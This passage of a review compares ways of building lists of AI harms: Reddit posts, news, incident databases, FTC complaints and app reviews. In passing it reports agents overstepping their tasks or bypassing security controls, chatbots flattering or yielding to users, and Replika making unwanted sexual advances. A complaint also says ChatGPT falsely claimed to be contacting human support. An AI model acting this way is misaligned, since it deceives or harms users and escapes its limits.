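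The 23 categories also separate problems that the Reddit taxonomy combines. The Reddit subcategory for runaway agents includes both agents that exceed their authority and agents stuck in a loop. In the smaller study, 7.5% of failures involve acting outside the task and 15.4% involve continuing without progress. A developer would address overreach with tighter permissions and loops with a rule for when to stop.

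### Whether frequent complaints are common experiences

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users of agents which failures they had encountered. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories, so 14 to 17 people judged each category. The ranking by experience was almost unrelated to the ranking on Reddit, with a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

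Excessive flattery or apology, for example, made up 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 participants who read about it had experienced it. Yielding to the user against the evidence made up 1.4%, and 15 of 17 had experienced it. Asking people to recall failures was no more reliable. When participants described a failure from memory, before they saw any scenarios, nobody mentioned flattery, and their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories.

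The correlation of 0.03 is only weak evidence that the two rankings are unrelated. With only 23 categories, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, and the small number of people per category weakens any correlation that exists. The rankings also measure different things, because the survey asked whether a failure had ever happened to someone, while a person may post about the same failure every week. Most participants were software engineers or researchers. Still, the study provides no evidence that ranking failures by number of posts also ranks them by number of users affected.

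Participants also considered the more severe failures harder to notice. If they are right, forum posts probably underrepresent some of the failures that matter most, such as an agent bypassing a security control while its user is doing something else.

### Sorting posts into ready-made categories

In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used existing categories instead of deriving them from the posts. They searched 51 subreddits for mentions of seven chatbots and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model sorted the problems it found into the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model chose the right category for 87% of 200 test items.

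Validity and reliability, which includes invented facts and misunderstood requests, took 58% of the 32,302 mentions. Accountability and transparency took 16%, security and resilience 9%, safety 6%, fairness 5%, privacy 4% and explainability 1%. The chatbots differed in which categories were larger or smaller than expected:

| Chatbot | More than expected | Less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Safety, fairness, explainability | Security, reliability |
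| Gemini | Privacy, reliability | Safety, security |
| Claude | Security | Privacy, fairness |
| DeepSeek | Security, privacy, transparency, fairness | Reliability, safety |
| Llama | Reliability, security | Fairness, safety, explainability, privacy |
| Qwen | Reliability | All others |
| Mistral | None | Safety, explainability |

"Expected" means the number of mentions a chatbot would have in a category if all seven had the same mix of complaints. The table compares only that mix, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was less safe than Claude. If a chatbot rarely makes factual errors, other complaints will make up a larger share of its total. The chatbots also attract different users. The statistical test treats every mention as independent, although dozens of comments in one thread may concern the same event.

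Ready-made categories make this kind of comparison possible, and a regulator who already uses the framework can read the results directly. The categories also show which topics users rarely raise. Explainability accounted for only 1%, although researchers have put great effort into explaining how models reach their answers. Some of these users said they would rather have a short answer, or even preferred the mystery. A list built only from posts would probably have had no heading for explainability, and nobody would have noticed that it was missing.

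Sorting complaints into seven categories puts some of them under headings that misdescribe them. Claude's excess of complaints under "Secure and Resilient" came mainly from unstable service, which a reader could easily mistake for a weakness against hackers. Li, Ma and colleagues discuss a user's complaint about Gemini's missing app icon under accountability and transparency. They recovered some of this detail by using a topic model to group short, model-written descriptions of each problem, but the headline figures still depend on the seven categories.

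### Conversations with Replika

Starting from existing categories failed outright for Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. They studied 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had shared on Reddit, mostly as screenshots, between March 2017 and March 2023. Their first codebook came from published taxonomies of AI harm. It listed outcomes such as financial loss and overlooked manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. They rebuilt it around the chatbot's behaviour, with help from research on human relationships, and arrived at 13 behaviours in six categories:

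- harassment and violence (34.3% of harmful instances)
- relational transgression, such as disregard, control or infidelity (25.9%)
- false information (18.7%)
- verbal abuse and hate (9.4%)
- encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm (7.4%)
- privacy violations (4.1%)

Nearly half of the first category is sexual misconduct, in which Replika made advances that users had refused or that involved minors. Zhang and colleagues also recorded who started each harmful exchange and whether the chatbot took part directly. These roles affect the remedy, since a chatbot that makes unwanted advances needs a different correction from one that goes along with a user's dangerous idea.

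The 34.3% is a share of the harmful instances, or about 10% of all the excerpts. The excerpts were moments that users thought worth sharing, and some users had staged them. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do.

The overall count of harmful excerpts may also be too high. Two researchers found harm in 454 of 2,000 excerpts (22.7%), but after GPT-4o labelled the rest, the share in the whole collection was 29.3%. The difference is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o probably labelled some excerpts as harmful that the researchers would not have.

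The conversations ended in early 2023 and describe an older Replika, but unwanted sexual content persists. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), which relies on companion users' own accounts, the most pervasive harm that had already happened was unsolicited sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) found a less obvious problem. They had a language model play nine vulnerable people, including some with depression or an eating disorder, in 1,674 exchanges with Replika. A language model judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, often because they mirrored or normalised something dangerous. The rate reached 62.5% when characters with an eating disorder talked about compensating for what they had eaten.

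The percentages aren't comparable, because the simulated users raised dangerous subjects on purpose. The difference in the kind of harm is more informative. A user who receives an unwanted sexual advance has an obvious reason to post a screenshot, but someone whose chatbot agrees that they should skip dinner may feel supported and see nothing to report.

### Forums in other languages

Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test their model on languages other than English. Two studies of Chinese social media suggest what an English-language list may miss.

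In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined posts on the Chinese platform RedNote after five state agencies issued rules for human-like AI services in April 2026. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors. Several large providers restricted or withdrew user-created companions, while others made adjustments and kept operating. Some users took this as proof that the withdrawals were the companies' choice rather than a legal requirement. Other users replied that the services differed in their safeguards and functions.

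Users also disagreed with officials about which relationships were risky and whether the restrictions were proportionate. The regulators treated emotional dependence as the harm, while many of the people affected thought the harm was losing the companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking on English-language Reddit also rose when platforms altered or closed companions. Yuan and colleagues could follow the argument over responsibility because they read 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies along with 89 posts. The Reddit taxonomy was built without comments, so it does not show users disagreeing with one another. Yuan and colleagues' study is interpretive, however, and does not estimate how common each view was.

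The other study is about Comment Robert, a chatbot that joins conversations on Chinese social media, often without users' consent. According to *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025), some people see it as a friend and others as a threat, and it sometimes endorses harmful ideas in a joking tone. Forums about particular AI products are a poor place to look for this harm, because the people who receive Robert's replies never chose to use a chatbot.

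## How harms are drawn from news reports and incident databases

Journalists regularly write about people who, like the recipients of Comment Robert's replies, never chose to use an AI system. Someone who wires money after hearing a relative's cloned voice has little reason to visit a forum about chatbots, but a local paper may well report the case. Some researchers collect news articles in bulk and use a language model to extract the harms. Others start from an incident database, where editors or software have already turned articles into cases.

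### From a million articles to a list of impacts

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses articles in bulk from English-language outlets in six countries. It follows a global analysis that the same researchers posted in January 2025. Both analyses cover January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers extract "impacts", meaning effects of an AI system on individuals, organisations, communities or society. They include predicted effects, so the results mix AI risks, such as a warning that AI will wipe out humanity, with AI harms, such as a reported wrongful arrest.

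| Stage | Global analysis | Six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Articles found | 1.2 million | 921,057 |
| From outlets on a curated list | – | 178,172 |
| With usable text | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Describing any impact | – | 20,935 |
| Describing negative impacts | 16,312 | 12,385 |
| Negative impacts extracted | 47,731 | 36,793 |

In both analyses, the model could read the text of fewer than 4% of the articles found. In the six-country analysis, most of the loss came from the curated list, which kept out press releases and news aggregators. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the remaining articles, because the others had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. The harms were therefore drawn from free news, which may differ from what subscribers read.

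The search terms also affect which harms are found. Allaham and colleagues took 31 of their 40 terms from New York Times articles and the other nine from AI Incident Database reports. A story about a benefits office that wrongly cut people off might use none of these terms, even if software made the decision.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then picked out the articles that described an impact. The researchers had read 300 articles and found an impact in 77% of them, while the model found one in 67% of the full collection. This gap is larger than the margin of error on 300 articles, which is about five points either way, so the model probably missed more articles than it wrongly included, perhaps 3,000 more. After that, it summarised the negative impacts in each article, and did this well in 48 of the 50 articles the researchers checked.

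For the global analysis, the researchers coded 1,060 impacts by hand, using a taxonomy built from government and company policies. They had to add 16 categories for impacts that did not fit, which is evidence that news can extend an official list. However, they could not reliably count how often each detailed category appeared, because the language model's average F1 score was only 0.60.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

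F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Reddit filter has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97, which gives an F1 of 0.81. F1 is lower than the simple average when precision and recall differ. A filter that is always right but finds only a tenth of the relevant items would have a simple average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. If precision and recall are both 0.60, four in ten of the items given a label don't belong under it, and the model misses four in ten of those that do. Counts of narrow categories would then be close to meaningless.

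Allaham and colleagues therefore analysed only six broad categories. Merging categories removes some errors, since it no longer matters if the model confuses two kinds of harm under the same heading. It also means the results don't show how common any of the 16 new categories is.

Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of the articles and legal and rights risks in 32.9%. Existential risks, which threaten humanity as a whole, appeared in 7.24%, and environmental risks in only 1.86%. News thus covers some of the society-wide subjects that were nearly absent from the Reddit taxonomy.

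### Differences between countries

For the six-country analysis, Allaham and colleagues switched to the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They labelled 300 impacts by hand, and GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.90 against their labels. The lowest score was 0.76, for human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI. The broad domains made classification easier but left little chance of finding a new kind of harm.

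| Share of each country's articles | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

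The first row shows how much the headings matter. The repository puts environmental damage in the same domain as inequality and job loss, so a reader might conclude that the environment is among the press's main concerns. The global analysis counted it separately and found it in fewer than 2% of articles.

Human-computer interaction was the least common category, at 9.3% of all articles. People can easily describe their growing dependence on a chatbot in a post, but a reporter has no obvious event to write about.

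Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East might explain the high figures for discrimination in South African and Israeli outlets, but they say they lack the local expertise to interpret such differences. The figure for a country such as South Africa may also largely reflect the interests of a few newsrooms whose websites are free. US outlets supplied 69 of the 105 news sites and 7,893 of the 12,385 articles, and the other countries averaged about seven sites each.

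### Political leaning

The global analysis also compared outlets by political leaning. Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Environmental risks appeared in 0.7% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 2.4% in left-leaning ones.

A list mined from an unbalanced set of outlets inherits these differences. The following figures show what a collection would contain if it drew on the two groups in different proportions:

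| Articles from left-leaning / right-leaning outlets | Existential risks | Environmental risks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| 50% / 50% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 10% / 90% | 8.9% | 0.9% |

Existential risks rank above environmental ones in every mixture, but the environmental share more than halves between the top row and the bottom one. If an analyst dropped topics that appear in under 1% of articles, environmental harm would disappear from the list made mostly from right-leaning outlets. An equal mixture isn't neutral either, because an analyst could just as reasonably weight outlets by readership.

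For the US part of the six-country analysis, Allaham and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places outlets in five groups from left to right. The two outer groups differed as follows:

| Share of articles | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
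| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The apparent partisan divide almost disappears when outlets closer to the centre are included. Right-centre outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2%. The figure is 37.2% for right and right-centre outlets combined, and 37.5% for left and left-centre outlets combined. The divide comes entirely from the outlets further right, which supplied only about 460 articles. The statistical test also treats these articles as independent, although one editor's preferences can shape hundreds of them.

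The content of the articles is stronger evidence of a divide than the percentages are. In the discrimination category, outlets on the right reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's training data could skew its answers against conservatives. Outlets on the left reported mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of colour, and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match. A single figure for discrimination, such as 36%, combines complaints from people who would want different and sometimes opposite changes to a model.

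Articles on the left and right differed in similar ways under other headings. On the safety of AI systems, articles on the left focused on weak safeguards, while those on the right raised the possibility of human extinction. On human-computer interaction, articles on the left discussed doctors who accept a system's output too readily, while those on the right discussed loneliness. Allaham and colleagues give these as examples and did not count how often each appeared, so the examples don't show how typical each concern is.

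Anyone who builds a list of harms from news can record the leaning of the outlet that reported each one, and write subcategories narrow enough to separate different complaints. A developer can then see when two groups both object to bias but mean different things by it.

### Three incident databases

An incident database takes care of some of the sorting in advance, because its unit is a case rather than an article. Fifty reports of one crash count once. Three databases supply most of the research:

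| Database | How cases get in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports and editors review them | Incident numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | People submit reports and editors review them | Over 2,000 cases |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Software collects them from world news | At least 7,027 entries |

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The figures for the last two databases come from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 7,027 entries from the monitor, so the monitor's total may be higher. Adding up the three sizes would count many cases more than once, because they appear in more than one database.

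Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Each incident has a number, a date and links to news reports about it. Its title usually keeps words such as "allegedly" where nobody has established the facts. For each incident, the AIAAIC Repository includes a written summary and records the technology involved, the ethical issues, the harms and what happened afterwards.

The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes between an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard, in which it plausibly could. It lists a contract to use AI for detecting mines as a hazard, because the article that OECD software found reported no actual harm. When a content recommendation feature processed personal data without consent, the monitor classed this as an incident. Its explanations for both classifications are marked "AI generated".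 The monitor also includes stories that are more about trade than about harm to anyone, such as one on the risk that Chinese AI projects face from relying on Nvidia's chips.

Human editors introduce their own distortions, and the AI Incident Database is unusually open about them. It added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, 108 in the next three months, and 148 between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), who edits the database's roundups, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. After noticing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases that the outside world had missed.

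That search produced at least 15 of the 148 new incidents, including 14 of the 25 cases in the roundup's category for political and civic influence operations. These cases were added because one editor had become curious. An analyst who took the database at face value would wrongly conclude that political manipulation with AI had surged in mid-2026, and that Kosovo, a country of under two million people, was at its centre. Some of the Kosovo cases dated from 2025, and other incidents in the same batch went back as far as 2020.

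The AI Incident Database offers a partial remedy by charting its reporting delays and the publications that supply its reports. An analyst can sort cases by the date they happened rather than the date editors added them. This keeps old cases from looking like a recent increase, though it doesn't remove the effect of editors' choices.

### Language models as classifiers

The AI Incident Database has too many reports for its volunteers to classify each one under several taxonomies. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Claude to do this. In one request, the model summarises an incident, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT repository's categories. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured facts, because commentary in the original reports had skewed its ratings. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had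 a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses this approach, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two experts independently classified 10 incidents and then agreed on a label for each rating. The researchers compared the classifications from eight language models with those labels. For severity, they measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

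The experts' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31 before they talked, which is usually read as "fair". On the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act, it was 0.56. Several models did at least as well as the experts on severity, but four of the eight models agreed with the experts' AI Act labels less often than expected by chance. The researchers then tried six revised prompts. With the best one, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five classifications.

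The result is encouraging, but the test favoured the model in two ways. First, the researchers chose the prompt using the same 10 incidents they scored it on, so they plan to hold some incidents back in future. Second, the human baseline measures how well one expert's labels matched the other's, while the model was scored against labels both experts had agreed on. Agreed labels usually contain less individual error and so are easier to match. A third expert scored against them might also have beaten the baseline.

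With 10 incidents, one changed answer moves some of the scores by 10 percentage points. A larger sample would reduce that effect, but it wouldn't resolve the low human agreement on severity. If experts can't agree on how serious a reported harm was, a precise severity score from a model mostly shows that the model is consistent.

Popchanovska and colleagues found another kind of error, in which a language model drops a hedge or the name of whoever made a claim. They had a model extract the actions that companies, courts and others took after an incident, and a second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles. The second model rated 86.7% faithful. Most of the errors were of this kind, and errors were more common in articles in languages other than English. When a model makes this error in a report of harm, the list presents an allegation as a fact.

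### 499 cases involving generative AI

Before surveying public awareness of AI risks, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues examined incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). They combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They left out the OECD's incident monitor because it uses software to select cases and defines an incident more broadly.

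Two researchers coded every incident. They trained on a tenth of the cases, worked separately on the rest, and resolved each disagreement through discussion. For each case they recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim, and everything that had gone wrong. They began with codes from earlier taxonomies and revised them as they read, ending with 41 harms in 12 categories.

Harms to people's autonomy were the most common, with 178 instances. Nearly all of these were impersonation (108) or the loss of rights over one's work or likeness (69). Political and economic harms followed with 106 instances, almost all involving political manipulation. There were 84 instances of misinformation.

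Most of the harm fell on people other than the user. Autonomy harms affected someone else in all but one case, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image or a company that paid a fraudster posing as its chief executive. Harm to reputation was the only kind that usually fell on users. The most frequent cause of harm to users was invented facts.

The causes fit this pattern. Problems with how people used the system contributed to 301 of the 499 incidents, including 198 in which the use was malicious. Invented facts contributed to only 56. Most Reddit posts about harm, by contrast, concern the person who wrote them. A company that relied only on forums might focus on making the model more reliable for customers and neglect the people those customers could hurt.

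Li and colleagues argue that people who choose to use generative AI get the benefits while others bear most of the harm, and that this breaks a mechanism of accountability. They recommend rules and outside oversight, since developers have little commercial reason to protect people who aren't their customers.

Some of the coding rules could have exaggerated the finding. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept the most severe, and they judged severity partly by how many people were affected. This favours harms to communities and society over harms to a single user. When reports didn't establish whether anyone had been hurt, the researchers assumed the worst. In one case a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong. But these rules are unlikely to explain the majority, because it consists largely of deepfakes,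 where the victim is plainly someone other than the user.

An earlier study of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues poses a more serious challenge, because it found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to technology, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI, not just generative AI. This is plausible, because a deepfake needs a third person as its subject. But the earlier study used language models to classify the cases, and the two teams may have distinguished users from bystanders differently. To settle the matter, one team would have to code generative and other cases by the same rules.

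The 499 cases contained a harm that Li and colleagues had not found in earlier taxonomies. They call it "overburdening ecosystems" and recorded it 26 times. For example, several magazines received so many AI-written stories that the editors closed their submission pages. The editors hadn't used AI, and each submission did little damage on its own, so neither a user forum nor a safety test of a single reply would easily have revealed the problem.

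### What becomes news

Li and colleagues caution that their counts probably don't represent how often harms occur. Reporters tend to cover what is sensational or easy for the public to grasp, such as deepfakes. Companies usually have no duty to publish problems in how they collect data or build safeguards, so those problems stay internal. Employees and students who use AI against the rules have good reason to hide it.

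Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden, which further limits what they record. The 499 cases include one each of job loss, addiction and over-reliance, while the Reddit taxonomy has tens of thousands of posts on the same subjects. Newsrooms also have little reason to keep covering a familiar harm, so the number of reported cases can level off while the harm keeps spreading.

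Famous people attract coverage too. Of the 27 scams in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, at least 14 used the likeness of a politician, celebrity or other well-known figure, among them the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney and the YouTuber MrBeast. Part of this pattern comes from the fraudsters, who pick faces that people trust. But a scam that impersonates a famous person is also easier to sell as a news story than one that impersonates a relative, so the true proportion of scams that rely on famous people is probably lower than in the roundup.

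Courts have an even stronger effect. At least nine incidents in the same roundup involve false citations or similar errors in court documents. These errors come to light because opponents check the citations, judges punish the mistakes in public, and reporters can read the rulings, so the count doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers are more careless with AI than other people. Popchanovska and colleagues cite research in which general-purpose language models invented material in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about US federal cases. If a tenant relied on such an answer and never went to court, no database would record it.

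Language is the other main limit on which harms these sources capture. The six-country analysis covered only English-language news, which left out the Indian and South African press in other languages, and it had no outlets from Latin America. A single editor, Atherton, found enough cases in the local news of one small country, Kosovo, to make up a tenth of a three-month batch. There is no reason to think Kosovo is unusual, so similar searches in other languages would probably turn up many more cases.

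Defenders of news as a source reply that journalists do more than repeat existing complaints. Allaham and colleagues cite investigations of the Dutch child benefits scandal and of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant in the United States will reoffend. A reporter who obtains thousands of COMPAS scores can tell whether the program treats Black and white defendants differently, which a defendant can't tell from a single score. Journalists are also independent of the companies involved and can reach the people affected, which a researcher with a collection of posts usually can't.

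The newer incidents include harms that are just as hard to notice. One allegation is that Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. Another is that petrol stations in California used pricing software to coordinate higher prices. The applicants and drivers would have had little to post about except a rejection or expensive petrol.

Like forum posts, news reports can show that a harm exists but not how common it is, because newsrooms choose what to investigate based on where they have sources, documents and money.

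## What complaints and product reviews add

People can complain about an AI system whether or not the news covers it. They usually name a product and ask for a remedy from someone with the power to act, such as a regulator or the company. People posting on a forum may name the product too, but their readers can rarely issue a refund or change the model. App store reviews fall in between. Each one is about a particular product and the developer can read it, but many reviewers write only a few words and don't ask for anything.

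### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, keeps complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel that law enforcement agencies also use. Two news outlets obtained complaints about chatbots through public records requests. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covers 93 complaints about ChatGPT from one year, and the latest ones it prints are from July 2025. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints about OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The two collections probably overlap, so adding them would count some complaints twice.

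Some of the complaints are about ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel, usage limits and fake ChatGPT sites. A few blame xAI for cryptocurrency services that have nothing to do with it. Others allege serious harm:

- A user in Virginia came to believe, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that assassins were after them, and stayed awake for more than 24 hours.
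- A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication.
- A user found that ChatGPT still knew their name and school after they had cleared its memory.
- A user had uncontrollable shaking and could not eat after OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o, and a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication.

The Utah complaint shows one advantage over first-person posts, because a relative can report delusions that the person affected would not.

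The number of complaints is tiny. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide when Gizmodo reported on the 93 complaints, or one complaint for every 7.5 million users. The rate among Americans would be higher, but still very low. By comparison, the Reddit filter flagged about 575,000 posts in 18 months. However, one person can read 200 complaints in a day or two without needing a language model to filter them, which avoids the errors such a filter would make.

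Complainants also ask for conflicting remedies. A user in Florida felt manipulated by ChatGPT's simulated intimacy and asked the FTC to push for warnings and limits on "emotionally immersive AI". Another user complained that GPT-5 was less empathetic than GPT-4o, which they had used in mental recovery work. OpenAI could not fully satisfy both with one default setting.

### How much of a complaint can be checked

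Complaints may be few, but many contain details that an investigator could verify. One from Washington state gives the date, the model, the subscription tier, the length of the conversation (57 minutes) and the number of exchanges (71). A Claude subscriber describes paying $100 a month for a plan advertised as having ten times the usage limits, then being cut off after a few replies. The companies could check these accounts against their logs. An engineer can test the complaint about ChatGPT's memory even without logs, by giving the system a name, deleting it, and seeing whether it comes back.

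Outsiders can check much less. The FTC removed identifying details before releasing the complaints, and neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify them.

A detailed complaint isn't necessarily reliable, either. The Washington complaint is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests a chatbot helped write it. Several other people offer a chatbot's confession as proof. In one case, ChatGPT had assured a user with dangerously high blood pressure that it was contacting human support every hour. According to the user, it later admitted this was false and explained that it was programmed to put the brand before customers' wellbeing. A transcript could confirm the false assurance, but the explanation is much weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of its motives whether or not the account is true.

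A single verified complaint is therefore enough to put a harm on a list and often to write a test for it.

### Whether the complaints led to an investigation

An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that complaints help the agency decide where to direct its investigations, but did not say whether it was using them to investigate any AI service.

The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by two broadcasters. Those reports did not identify the conduct under examination. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connect the subpoenas to safety incidents. Both companies had reported incidents of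 their own. Consumer complaints may have contributed, but these reports don't establish that they did.

### Five million app reviews

App stores hold far more material than regulators do. For *The Best Ends by the Best Means*, Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán (2024) collected 5.86 million Google Play reviews of ten apps, including Facebook, TikTok, Uber and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The newest reviews are from March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of the apps are not primarily AI products.

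Only one review in a first random sample of 50 raised an ethical concern, so the researchers used 109 keywords to narrow the set to about 330,000 reviews. Two people labelled 3,101 of these by hand, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, and 1,919 (62%) raised an ethical concern.

The most frequent concerns were censorship, identity theft and safety. The researchers started from an expert framework published in 2011 and added nine categories while they read reviews. Censorship and identity theft were among the additions, which is good evidence that reviews can fill gaps in an expert list.

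The order of the concerns is less reliable. After labelling 2,000 reviews, the researchers searched for more examples of each concern that was still rare, using keywords specific to it. They did this for identity theft and safety but not for privacy, which was already common, so privacy probably ranks lower than it should.

Timing also affected the results. Tjikhoeri and colleagues took at most a million reviews per app, which covered less than three months for YouTube but more than nine years for LinkedIn. One peak in censorship complaints came in the week of 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, when platforms were restricting posts by and about Donald Trump. All ten reviews in that peak were about the censorship of right-wing views. The researchers warn that their ranking may not hold for the whole app store.

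Reviews also contain praise that looks like a complaint. The researchers counted every mention of addiction as a concern, even when the reviewer only meant that they loved the app. Reviews that mentioned addiction averaged 4.0 stars, compared with 1.2 for those about censorship.

The researchers then trained classifiers to find reviews that raise a concern. The best reached a precision and recall of 0.94, but on a collection where 62% of reviews were relevant. These scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the irrelevant reviews. At the same rates, in an unfiltered collection of 10,000 reviews where 2% are relevant, it would correctly flag 188 and wrongly flag about 960, for a precision of 0.16. The actual precision may be higher, because a typical unfiltered review ("great app") is easier to reject than one that contains a suspicious keyword.

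### Filtering in two stages

In *CMER*, Sorathiya and Ginde (2025) set out to find the privacy and security concerns in investment app reviews that keyword searches miss. Keyword searches also return irrelevant reviews. For example, a search for "social security" finds a complaint about a glitch in uploading a document.

The CMER method has two stages. In the first, a small language model estimates how likely each review is to imply each of 17 statements, such as "The app collects more financial data than necessary". A review moves to the second stage if one statement scores at least 0.85 or three score at least 0.75. There, a larger model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) gives five yes-or-no answers on whether the review concerns privacy or security, and CMER uses the majority answer.

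The researchers tested both stages on reviews that people had already labelled, then ran them on a much larger collection of one- and two-star reviews:

| | Labelled test reviews | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3,519 (1,058 relevant) | 382,432 |
| After the first stage | 1,805 (927 relevant) | 14,678 |
| After the second stage | 1,193 (896 relevant) | 3,160 (2,178 relevant) |

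In the test, the two stages together had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.85. The first stage missed 131 relevant reviews, and the second missed another 31. In the larger collection, people checked all 3,160 results, and precision was 0.69.

The filter accepted 12% of the irrelevant test reviews. At that rate, it would have accepted about 46,000 reviews from the larger collection, but it accepted only 982. An earlier study had selected the test reviews by keyword, so even the irrelevant ones resembled privacy complaints. A test on keyword matches can therefore greatly overstate how many irrelevant reviews a filter will accept from an ordinary collection.

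The earlier study's keywords had found 1,058 relevant reviews, and CMER found another 2,178 that contained none of them. The keywords therefore caught at most a third of the relevant low-rated reviews. The 109 keywords used by Tjikhoeri and colleagues may have missed a similar share, although their list was broader and nobody has measured its recall.

CMER can find new wordings of known concerns but is unlikely to discover a new kind of harm, because someone has to write its 17 statements in advance. Restricting the search to low-rated reviews would also exclude most users who describe an addiction enthusiastically.

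### Reviews of mental health chatbots

In *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps*, Rahman and Chaudhry (2026) tried to discover new concerns. They collected 88,241 reviews of five chatbots that offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy: Wysa, Woebot, Youper, Sintelly and Elomia. They removed reviews that were very short, hard to read or not in English, which left 65,948. A topic model sorted these into 35 topics, and a language model matched each topic's most typical words to an ethical principle. If no principle was similar enough, they treated the topic as a candidate for a new concern.

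The final list had 11 established principles and 11 additional concerns, including emotional dependency and digital fatigue. Privacy, which had the most negative sentiment, appeared in 17.2% of reviews, followed by transparency at 12.5%. Emotional dependency appeared in 8.3%.

These percentages depend on the match between topics and principles, for which Rahman and Chaudhry report no error rate. Their F1 score of 0.86 is for sentiment only. Some of the published matches are hard to defend. Rahman and Chaudhry assign a topic with the words "anxiety", "depression", "stress" and "panic" to explainability and transparency, and one with "free", "pay", "subscription" and "money" to human wellbeing. A user's review saying that Wysa helped with panic attacks could therefore count towards the transparency total. The list of 22 concerns is a useful set of ideas to investigate, but the percentages are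 not a sound basis for setting priorities.

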